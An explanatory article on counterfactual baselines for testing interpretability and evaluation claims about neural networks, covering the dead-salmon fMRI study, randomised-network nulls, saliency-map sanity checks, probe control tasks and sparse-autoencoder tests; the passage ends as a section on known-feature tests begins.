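# Counterfactual baselines for testing claims about AI interpretability and evaluation

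## What a counterfactual baseline is

A counterfactual baseline is a rerun of a study with one assumption changed, to test whether the finding depends on that assumption. Researchers use these baselines to check claims about what happens inside a neural network (interpretability) and about what an AI system can do or tends to do (evaluation). In interpretability, the problem these reruns test for is named after a brain-imaging study of a dead fish.

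In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what each person was feeling. The fish had come dead from a market an hour before the scan, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small cells, or voxels, and measures a signal in each that depends on blood oxygen. The analysis compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. A voxel counted as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand tests. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 met this threshold and several of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity, so part of the dead salmon's brain appeared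 to respond to human emotions.

Chance explains most of this, since a one-in-a-thousand test run 8,064 times should give about eight false positives. Signals in neighbouring voxels also rise and fall together, partly because the software smooths the image, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like brain regions. The analysis lacked a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests. One common correction limits the chance of any false positive across all the tests, and another limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. Bennett and colleagues applied both and found no significant voxels with either, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

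Bennett and colleagues were criticizing ordinary practice. In the full paper, published under the same title in 2010, they counted how many brain-imaging studies from 2008 had made the correction: 193 of 260 in *NeuroImage*, 15 of 25 in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, and 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. Many of the rest relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size, much the same rule that had produced the false result in the salmon.

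The study contains two counterfactual baselines. The researchers scanned a dead fish instead of a living subject, which showed that the analysis could report brain activity where there was none. They also replaced the uncorrected thresholds with corrected ones, and this showed that the uncorrected thresholds were the cause. The fish alone would not have identified the cause, since a faulty scanner might have produced the same blobs.

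*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, applies the lesson to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" only for cases where a researcher runs a complete analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. Most of the field's main methods have at some time produced such explanations for networks with random weights.

### Networks, methods and tests

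A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called that layer's activations. How a layer transforms its input depends on its weights, which start out random and change during training.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, treats those directions only as candidates whose meaning and causal role still need to be checked.

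A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, researchers claim, produces a particular behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the circuit a search finds depends on how researchers draw the network's graph, which variables they alter and how they score the circuit's match to the behaviour. Researchers usually study circuits by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with another value, such as zero, and observing what happens to the output.

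In evaluation, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A harness is the software around a model during a benchmark, and it sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. Scores depend on these settings as well as on the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that even the choice of company that serves the model can materially change its capabilities.

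### The kinds of baseline and their two directions

Counterfactual baselines differ in what the rerun changes, and so in what ought to happen if the original claim is sound.

| Kind | What the rerun changes | Example | Expected result if the claim is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null baseline | The object of study: a case built to lack the thing claimed | A random network in place of the trained one | The effect shrinks or vanishes |
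| Comparison group | The people or the conditions they work under | Participants with a search engine and no AI | The outcome differs by the effect claimed |
| Rival method | The method: a simpler or differently designed one on the same task | A count of words in place of a probe | The rival does clearly worse |
| Alternative specification | The analysis: method, metric, threshold, prompt, seed and so on | Another way of scoring the same answers | The conclusion persists |
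| Alternative framing | The wording, scenario or theory through which the test poses its question | A reworded prompt | The conclusion persists |

An unchanged result counts against a claim if the researcher has swapped the trained network for a random one, but supports the claim if the researcher has reworded the prompt. Anyone who reads "the finding was robust to our control" therefore needs to know which kind of control it was.

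Comparing a method with a rival tests a slightly different claim, that the method was worth building. If a word count detects angry messages as well as an elaborate probe does, that claim fails for the probe, even though the network may well represent the messages' anger.

Whether a change should remove an effect or preserve it depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a researcher shuffles the words of every sentence. If the claim is that a network tracks grammar, the shuffled text is a null baseline and the effect should disappear. If the claim is that the network tracks topic, shuffling is closer to a change of framing and the effect should mostly remain. A researcher who chooses between these predictions after seeing the results can interpret almost any result as support for the claim.

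The choice of comparison also settles what question the study answers. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, illustrate this with coffee and blood pressure. They write the effect on person *i* as a difference between two outcomes:

effect on *i* = Y*ᵢ*(coffee) − Y*ᵢ*(comparison)

The effect of coffee on blood pressure is defined only once we choose what to compare coffee with. Comparing it with decaffeinated coffee measures the effect of caffeine. Comparing it with water measures the effect of everything in coffee except the fluid. Comparing it with drinking nothing includes the effect of the fluid too, and drinking any fluid raises some people's blood pressure for a while. The baseline matters in the same way for neural networks. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while keeping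 the trained word vectors and randomising only the layers above them tests whether those layers add anything to the word vectors.

Evaluation results also need something to be compared with. A score of 10% on a benchmark may be dismal or remarkable, and the International Network recommends human or other baselines partly to tell which. Studies of "uplift", which measure how much an AI system improves people's performance at a task, need a comparison group that uses whatever people would have used without the AI system, such as an internet search.

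The word "baseline" has another meaning in attribution methods, which divide the credit for a network's output among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of an image. Many of these methods use a reference input, such as an all-black image, as the baseline, and credit each pixel with its share of the difference between the network's output on the real image and its output on the black one. The reference input is a setting of the method rather than a rerun, but a researcher who changes it and runs the attribution again has made a counterfactual baseline in the sense used above.

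### Positive and negative controls

Laboratory scientists have long used checks of this kind. A negative control is a case where they know the effect is absent, and a positive control is a case where they know it is present. Both check whether the test works. Hunter and colleagues describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a layer that shields them from antibiotics. Some samples receive a drug already known to block the film completely, and some receive nothing. If film appears despite the drug, or fails to appear in the untreated samples, the results for the new compounds are worth little.

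Negative controls are useful because they sometimes show an effect where none is expected. In a study of electrical brain stimulation that Hunter and colleagues also discuss, response accuracy changed significantly in some healthy volunteers who had received no intervention. Something other than the stimulation was affecting the scores, which made it harder to attribute the gains in the stimulated groups to the stimulation.

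*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out guidance for epidemiology, where the standard definition of a negative control has two conditions. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome in question, and it must share the sources of bias that threaten the main result. The salmon meets both conditions, because it had no thoughts but was scanned in the same sort of machine and analysed with the same software as a living subject. An empty data file would have met only the first. The uncorrected analysis would have found no activity in it, so nobody would have learned anything from the test. For the same reason, a random network is a useful control for a probe only if the architecture, the inputs and the probe's training all match the original.

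Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls*, a paper on their concepts and caveats, notes that a researcher testing for confounding may get a spurious result on the control because of measurement error, or a clean result because two biases happen to cancel. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to write down beforehand what they will count as a null result, so that they aren't tempted to loosen the criterion afterwards.

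The same random network can serve as a negative control and as a null baseline. As a negative control, it tests whether the method reports something where there is nothing. As a null baseline, it provides the level from which the researcher measures the effect. A method also needs a positive control, because a method that never reports anything would pass every negative control. The positive control is a network in which someone has planted a mechanism at a known location.

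### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a language model has learned to represent sentiment. She collects film reviews, half positive and half negative, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. She trains a probe on some of the reviews and tests it on the others. The probe is right 80% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time, so she reports an effect of 30 percentage points.

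She then builds a null baseline by giving a network of the same architecture random weights and repeating every step with the same reviews, the same split and the same kind of probe. This probe is right 74% of the time. The random network has learned nothing, but the reviews already contain words like "dreadful" and "delightful", and the random layers scramble such differences without erasing them. Of the 30 points, 24 were available without training the network, so training accounts for the other 6.

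Whether a 6-point gap is a finding depends on how much random networks vary. If twenty of them score between 72% and 76%, the trained network is well above their range, but if they score between 66% and 82%, it falls within it. If the trained network is above the range, the researcher next tries an alternative specification, such as a different collection of reviews. She hoped random networks would score differently from the trained one, but now she hopes the gap will stay the same. If the trained network scores 77% on the new reviews and random ones average 71%, the 6-point gap has held. If the scores are 73% and 72%, the finding was specific to the first collection.

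Anyone who only wants to sort film reviews by reading that layer can still do so with 80% accuracy. The new baseline reduces only the part of that figure that supports a claim about learning. Guessing was a fair baseline for testing whether sentiment can be read from this layer, but a poor one for testing whether training put it there.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the same logic to circuits in a model that writes simple children's stories. It ablated each candidate circuit and measured what fraction of the expected next word's probability remained. The median was 0.12 for circuits of 20 neurons, whereas ablating 11 randomly chosen neurons left a fraction of 0.998. The gap is too large to be explained by the different number of neurons, but random neurons are a weak baseline because many of them may have been inactive on that prompt. Random neurons that were as active as those in the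 circuit would have made a harder test.

### Four ways a claim can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can go wrong, and no single rerun catches them all. The paper begins by fixing what an explanation has to do. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network (what would the output be if this component were set to zero?), a class of permitted explanations (all linear probes, say, or all circuits) and a measure of error, D. The loss of an explanation *e* is its average error over the questions *q*:

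L(*e*) = average over *q* of D(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* predicts)

The best explanation in the class is the one with the lowest loss.

Estimation error arises because the researcher sees only a finite sample of questions and inputs, and may pick an explanation that did well on that sample by luck. The salmon's active voxels were an example of this error. The usual statistical remedies are more data, repeated runs with different random seeds, and correction for multiple comparisons.

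A claim can also fail because the whole class of explanations fits badly, which statisticians call misspecification. For example, if a network stores the days of the week as points around a circle and a researcher permits only linear explanations, even the best of them will have a high loss, and more data will only make the estimate of that loss more precise. The paper recommends that researchers report the remaining loss of the explanation they selected, so that readers can see whether the class was adequate.

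In other cases the researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another. The 80% in the worked example correctly measured how well a probe could read sentiment. The error was to treat it as evidence of what the network had learned. Null baselines catch much of this kind of error, as the paper argues, but not all of it. The remaining 6 points still measure what a probe can read. Testing whether the network uses that information to produce its output requires ablation or some other intervention.

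The remaining failure occurs when several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A question is identifiable if the permitted evidence supports only one answer. The paper gives a tiny network where the evidence supports more than one. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit behind the output and tests each candidate by setting every node outside it to zero. The circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, as do the circuit with only B and the circuit with both. A preference for small circuits rules out the circuit with both, even though it is the full description of the network. No reasonable preference for simplicity gives a reason to choose between A and B, because the two nodes are interchangeable.

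A different experiment can tell the circuits apart. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes.

The paper considers this the deepest of the four failures and argues that it affects the most common interpretability tasks. Its proof covers only the two-node network, and the wider claim rests on a survey of published failures, so it remains uncertain how common the problem is in large models. Null baselines don't detect it, because A and B both exist in the network and either would easily outperform a random network. Alternative specifications are more likely to detect it, since a second search with a different seed may return B where the first returned A. A multiverse analysis looks for such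 disagreements systematically by running every defensible specification.

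## Randomised networks and shuffled labels as null tests

The most direct null baseline for a claim about what a network has learned is a set of networks with the same architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect) but random weights, as in the film-review example. A researcher can use this baseline with any interpretability method, not just probes. She runs the method on the trained network and on many random ones, and compares the results on a measure chosen beforehand, such as how closely a circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour. This takes little compute if the method works on a finished network, because she does not have to retrain the network.

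### What each null removes

Randomising every weight is the least selective option. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others and advises researchers to report which they used, because each null removes something different. In the table, embeddings are the vectors a language model looks up for each token (a word or piece of a word) before its first layer, and blocks are the layers that follow.

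| Null | What it destroys | What it keeps | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Everything the network learned | The architecture and the inputs | Whether training contributed anything to the result |
| Blocks random, embeddings kept | What the blocks learned | The trained word vectors | Whether the blocks add anything to the word vectors |
| Activations rotated | The identity of single neurons | Distances and angles between activations | Whether the result depends on particular neurons |
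| Labels shuffled | The link between inputs and labels | The inputs and the frequency of each label | Whether the result depends on that link |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network learned later | Whatever it learned earlier | When in training the result appears |

Rotation is useless for testing claims that rest on the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe. A rotation multiplies each activation vector *x* by a matrix *R* that turns the space without stretching it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum *w*·*x*, and a probe with weights *Rw* gets exactly the same sum from the rotated activations, because (*Rw*)·(*Rx*) = *w*·*x*. A probe trained on the rotated activations will therefore do as well as one trained on the originals, whatever the network has learned. Rotation can test the claim that single neurons stand for recognisable things, because each coordinate of the rotated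 activations is a mixture of many neurons. If the mixtures look just as recognisable, single neurons are not special in this respect.

Researchers can shuffle labels in two different experiments. They can shuffle the labels before training the network, which tests whether an explanation reflects what the network learned about the labels. Or they can leave the network unchanged and shuffle only the labels used to train a probe, which measures how much the probe can achieve by its own learning.

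A partly trained checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) needs more care than the other baselines because nobody designed it to lack the claimed property. It works as a null only if we have reason to think the network had not yet learned that property, for instance because it still failed at the task.

### Saliency maps

Randomisation tests became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for the chosen class. Gradient maps look noisy, and researchers had proposed many refinements, often guided by how good the pictures looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the trained network at all.

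They randomised the weights from the output layer downwards, one block after another, and compared the map at each step with the original. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, this "cascading" randomisation took 17 steps and ended with a fully random network. Separately, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact, to find out which layers each map depended on. They also ran the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

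Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which computes its map at the last convolutional layer, changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation, which gets crisper pictures by discarding negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM maps by guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

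For two further methods, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the sign of each pixel's score, which indicates whether the pixel counted for or against the class. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. In maps from both, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had become random, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But randomisation scrambled the signs. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that anyone comparing the maps by eye would have missed.

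In the label test, the labels of the training images were permuted and each network was trained until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, and maps from integrated gradients and gradient-times-input showed the shape of the input clearly enough that an analyst could have mistaken them for explanations.

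Adebayo and colleagues traced these results to the input image and the network's architecture. An image of a digit is zero everywhere except along the strokes, so multiplying it by any gradient, even a random one, produces a map showing the digit. In a network with a single layer of 3×3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around that pixel are active. The pattern of active units is constant across a uniform patch of the image but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map without any training. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A method that behaves like an edge detector cannot help find a fault in a trained network, since it would produce the same map whether or not the network had the fault.

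### Objections and repairs

Two maps can be alike because both are right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and an accurate method would highlight it for both. In their account the task is a confounder, because it determines the trained network as well as the images on which researchers compare the maps. They therefore define the effect of training on the map for an image *x* as an average over the tasks *t* that the image could have come from:

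effect(*x*) = Σ*ₜ* [map(*x*, network trained on *t*) − map(*x*, random network)] × Pr(*t* | *x*)

The original tests used only natural tasks, where the difference in brackets may be small for reasons unrelated to the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where it ought to be large. In one, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed a photograph from one group of classes beside a photograph from a second group, and the correct label was the class of the photograph from the first group. For an espresso beside a baboon, the maps highlighted both objects when the network was random or pretrained but not yet trained on these pairs. After training on the pairs, they highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on all these tasks.

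These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the trained network, but they give weaker support for using it. Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye, and they already knew the correct answer because they had designed the tasks. With an ordinary photograph of one centred object, a user still cannot tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones. Results also vary with the kind of data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the checks on text and found that they could not directly carry over the conclusions from images.

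Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between randomisation tests and a test based on blurring. In the blurring test, they replaced the regions that each method ranked highest with blurred patches, one after another, and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. A good map should find the regions whose loss lowers the score most. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than all three under randomisation. The same was true of several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards from the output one layer at a time.

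Noise accounts for part of the conflict. A common score for comparing two maps A and B is structural similarity, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to its minimum. A "method" that ignored the network and returned random dots would therefore get an excellent result in the sanity check. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which helps the plain gradient to pass.

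A faithful map may also change little because randomisation leaves some of the network's processing intact. The lower layers stay unchanged for most of the cascade. If they do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map must leave it blank before and after. Strong activations also tend to stay influential after randomisation. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for two groups of activations that feed into a neuron with random weights. If the groups are equal in number and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. In networks with skip connections, which carry a copy of the activations around a layer, randomising one layer may barely alter the output. When Binder and colleagues did this to ResNet-34,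 the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the network's weights. They advise using the test only for a yes-or-no answer, not to rank the methods that pass. Their point about intact lower layers applies less to the last step of the cascade, where every layer is random and guided backpropagation still produced the same picture. They admit that blurring patches is also an imperfect standard, since it tests the classifier on images unlike any it was trained for.

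Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer two fixes for the test, both of which had appeared in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). One uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise on the score. The other replaces similarity scores with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is randomised, so a method that returned noise from the beginning would score low. The workshop paper reports that both versions made the test more reliable. The complexity version assumes that a faithful map of a random network is disorderly, but Adebayo and colleagues got edge-like maps from a random one-layer network, which casts some doubt on that assumption.

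Researchers still use the original cascade and sometimes conclude more from it than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. Low similarity is evidence that the maps depend on the weights, but random dots would also have given low similarity. That conclusion therefore needs a different test, such as blurring the regions and measuring how the score changes.

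### Control tasks for probes

Probes raise a different problem because they are themselves trained. If a probe classifies words correctly from a network's activations, the network may have already organised the information, or the probe may have learned to work out the answer itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself by training it on a task that the network cannot have learned.

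Take part-of-speech tagging, where the probe has to say whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb and so on. To build the control task, a researcher goes through the vocabulary and gives every distinct word a random tag, then relabels the whole corpus accordingly. If "walk" draws "preposition", it is a preposition wherever it occurs. The labels are consistent, so a probe can learn them, but they have no connection to grammar, so the only way to learn them is word by word. This matters because a probe can do well on the real task in the same way, by memorising that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb", as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains in applying the method to African languages. Hewitt and Liang then define

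selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a linear probe scores 95% on real tags and 70% on random ones, while a probe with an extra layer scores 96% and 90%. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on real tags, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 6 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe. It could have reached most of its score by memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in part-of-speech tagging, where linear and bilinear probes matched the accuracy of multi-layer probes and were more selective. On a harder task, predicting which words in a sentence depend on which, multi-layer probes were more accurate. Hewitt and Liang could make those probes more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the usual way of restraining them, often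 didn't achieve this.

The method assumes that a representation cannot hold any information about random labels, an assumption that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. The paper's probe, which gets its answers by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, though another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. The assumption is doubtful because the control label is a function of the word, so any activation that preserves the word's identity also contains the information needed to find the label. A high control score may therefore reflect both the probe's capacity to memorise and how well the network preserves word identity.

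The control has to match whatever shortcut the probe could take, which is not always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Against the second control, all 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1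 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

For properties that are numbers instead of categories, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographic knowledge, shuffled the targets ten times and reported 1 − (error on the real task / average error on the shuffled task). The result is 0 if the probe's error is the same on real and shuffled targets, and 1 if it makes no errors on the real ones.

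According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that we cannot tell whether the probe relied on the network's structure or on something spurious. The structure may still be present when selectivity is low.

### A p-value from random networks

All these comparisons need a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to be luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a standard Monte Carlo test. The researcher scores the trained network, scores B random networks in the same way, and computes

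p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the trained network as one of the draws. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to land at any rank among the B + 1 networks, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). This keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any B, though a larger B allows a smaller minimum p.

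In the earlier film-review example, the trained network scored 80% and twenty random networks scored between 72% and 76%. Since no random network reached 80%, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one had reached 80%, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095. With only ten random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/11, or about 0.091, so no gap between the trained and random networks would be large enough to pass. With a hundred, the smallest possible p is about 0.0099.

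Twenty random networks are therefore enough for one comparison but not for several. A researcher who tests each of the twelve layers of the language model BERT, and divides the threshold by twelve to account for the multiple tests, needs a p-value below about 0.0042. That takes at least 239 random networks. The same test applies to other methods. For example, the null can be random circuits of matching size when testing a circuit, or random networks when testing a sparse autoencoder.

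### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three kinds of probe, each time with B = 100.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer of BERT, a linear probe classified sentences as positive or negative from activations averaged across the sentence. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer. However, their performance was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on BERT networks with random weights, although the gap grew towards the later layers.

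For parts of speech, the probes took one token at a time from 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier work had found, and only those layers scored significantly above the random networks. Even in those layers, the effect was much smaller than when measured against the naive baseline of always guessing the most common tag.

The place-name experiment kept the embeddings and randomised only the blocks. It used pythia-160m, a small language model, and data from Gurnee and Tegmark, who had reported that language models represent space. Linear probes had to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks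 did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers the difference was statistically clear, at about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. The gap in R² can still be small, because the number of standard deviations also depends on how little the random networks' scores vary.

The paper concludes that the model eventually encodes more about space than its embeddings contain. Beating random blocks is not quite enough to show this, because random blocks lose information and trained blocks that merely preserved the embeddings would beat them too. To show that the trained blocks add something, a researcher has to compare the trained layers with both the 0.38 from the random blocks and the 0.45 from the embeddings.

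BERT's layers contain information about sentiment even though the sentiment result failed the test, since the probes read it from every layer. Random networks contain it too, because they preserve some of the differences between words, as in the film-review example. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech, where much of the information is available from the tokens before the network computes anything. The test measures how much the trained network improves on a random one, and a failure means that the experiment did not detect an improvement.

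Training may still improve the probe's accuracy. A thousand sentences may be too few to reveal a small improvement, and averaging over a sentence discards word order, which a trained network might have captured better than a random one ("not good, just long" and "good, not just long" contain the same words). If random networks already score close to 100%, a trained network can hardly score higher, whatever it has learned. The paper suggests adding a task whose answer a linear probe cannot get from the tokens alone. Working out which of two people a pronoun refers to might be one. Random networks should score close to chance on such a task, so if a trained network did no better, that would be better evidence that it hadn't made the answer available to a linear probe.

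## Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one stands for. This makes an SAE harder to check than a probe, which researchers train to detect a property they choose and can test on labelled examples. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Random baselines test whether a high score is evidence that an SAE has found those features.

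### Encoding, reconstruction and the usual scores

An SAE turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, z, and then turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent. The function f sets most latents to zero, and a latent "fires" when its value is above zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. If only latents 17 and 402 fire, with values 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction x̂ is 3 times direction 17 plus 0.5 times direction 402, plus the constant b_dec. So the encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

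Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping down the number of latents that fire. In the original design, f replaces negative numbers with zero (a function called ReLU), and the loss on each activation is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j

where λ sets the penalty for firing. Later designs control firing more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent. All of them rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. If that is right, an SAE's directions ought to line up with the network's features.

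The usual score for reconstruction is

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean.

Three other scores are meant to show whether the latents are meaningful. In automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent based on the passages where it fires most strongly, and another uses the description to predict where else the latent fires. Sparse probing finds the latent, or the few latents, that best separate texts with some concept from texts without it, and trains a probe on only those. Causal editing, usually with a test called RAVEL, swaps latent values between two inputs. If a researcher moves the right values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages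 how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the randomisation test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained a separate SAE for each layer they studied, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 firing at a time.

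The experiment included the trained models and three random versions of them. The first version had all its weights redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. The second was made the same way but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the checkpoint saved before training began. There was also a negative control, which used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so that no token had a consistent vector.

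In Pythia-6.9b, the interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. The scoring procedure therefore did not score everything highly, which makes the overlap harder to dismiss. The trained and random networks were also generally closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by researchers at Anthropic that the score distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

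Heap and colleagues also trained a badly undersized SAE on Pythia-1b, with only 2 latents per dimension and 4 firing at a time. It explained clearly less variance, but its interpretability score stayed about the same.

What did separate the networks was a measure of how many different tokens a latent responds to. Let p_t be the share of a latent's activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token t. The entropy

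H = −Σ p_t log p_t

is zero if the latent fires on a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low. One latent from an untrained network fired on the word "trainers" and another on "Fest". Only the trained network had many latents that fired on a variety of tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

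Heap and colleagues give a reason why random layers might preserve such features. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Ds, where s is a sparse list of features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)s. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. In toy experiments, a random two-layer network made even structureless Gaussian inputs look sparser, so the architecture itself may add some apparent structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

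Defenders of SAEs replied in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They argued that single-token latents are the easiest kind to describe, because "fires on this word" is a complete and testable description, so a random network full of them will score well. One contributor pointed out that Anthropic had already examined a random one-layer model in its first SAE paper, in 2023, and had found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the rest. Another contributor blamed the evaluation method and expected the features of random networks to be much worse on inspection.

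The entropy results support this reply, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features. A random transformer carries the identity of each token, so an SAE that recovers that identity has described the network correctly. But a high average score does not show that the SAE has found learned, abstract features.

### A test with known features

Tests on random networks don't show whether an SAE finds the right features when they exist. As a positive control, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested this on artificial activations whose features they had chosen.

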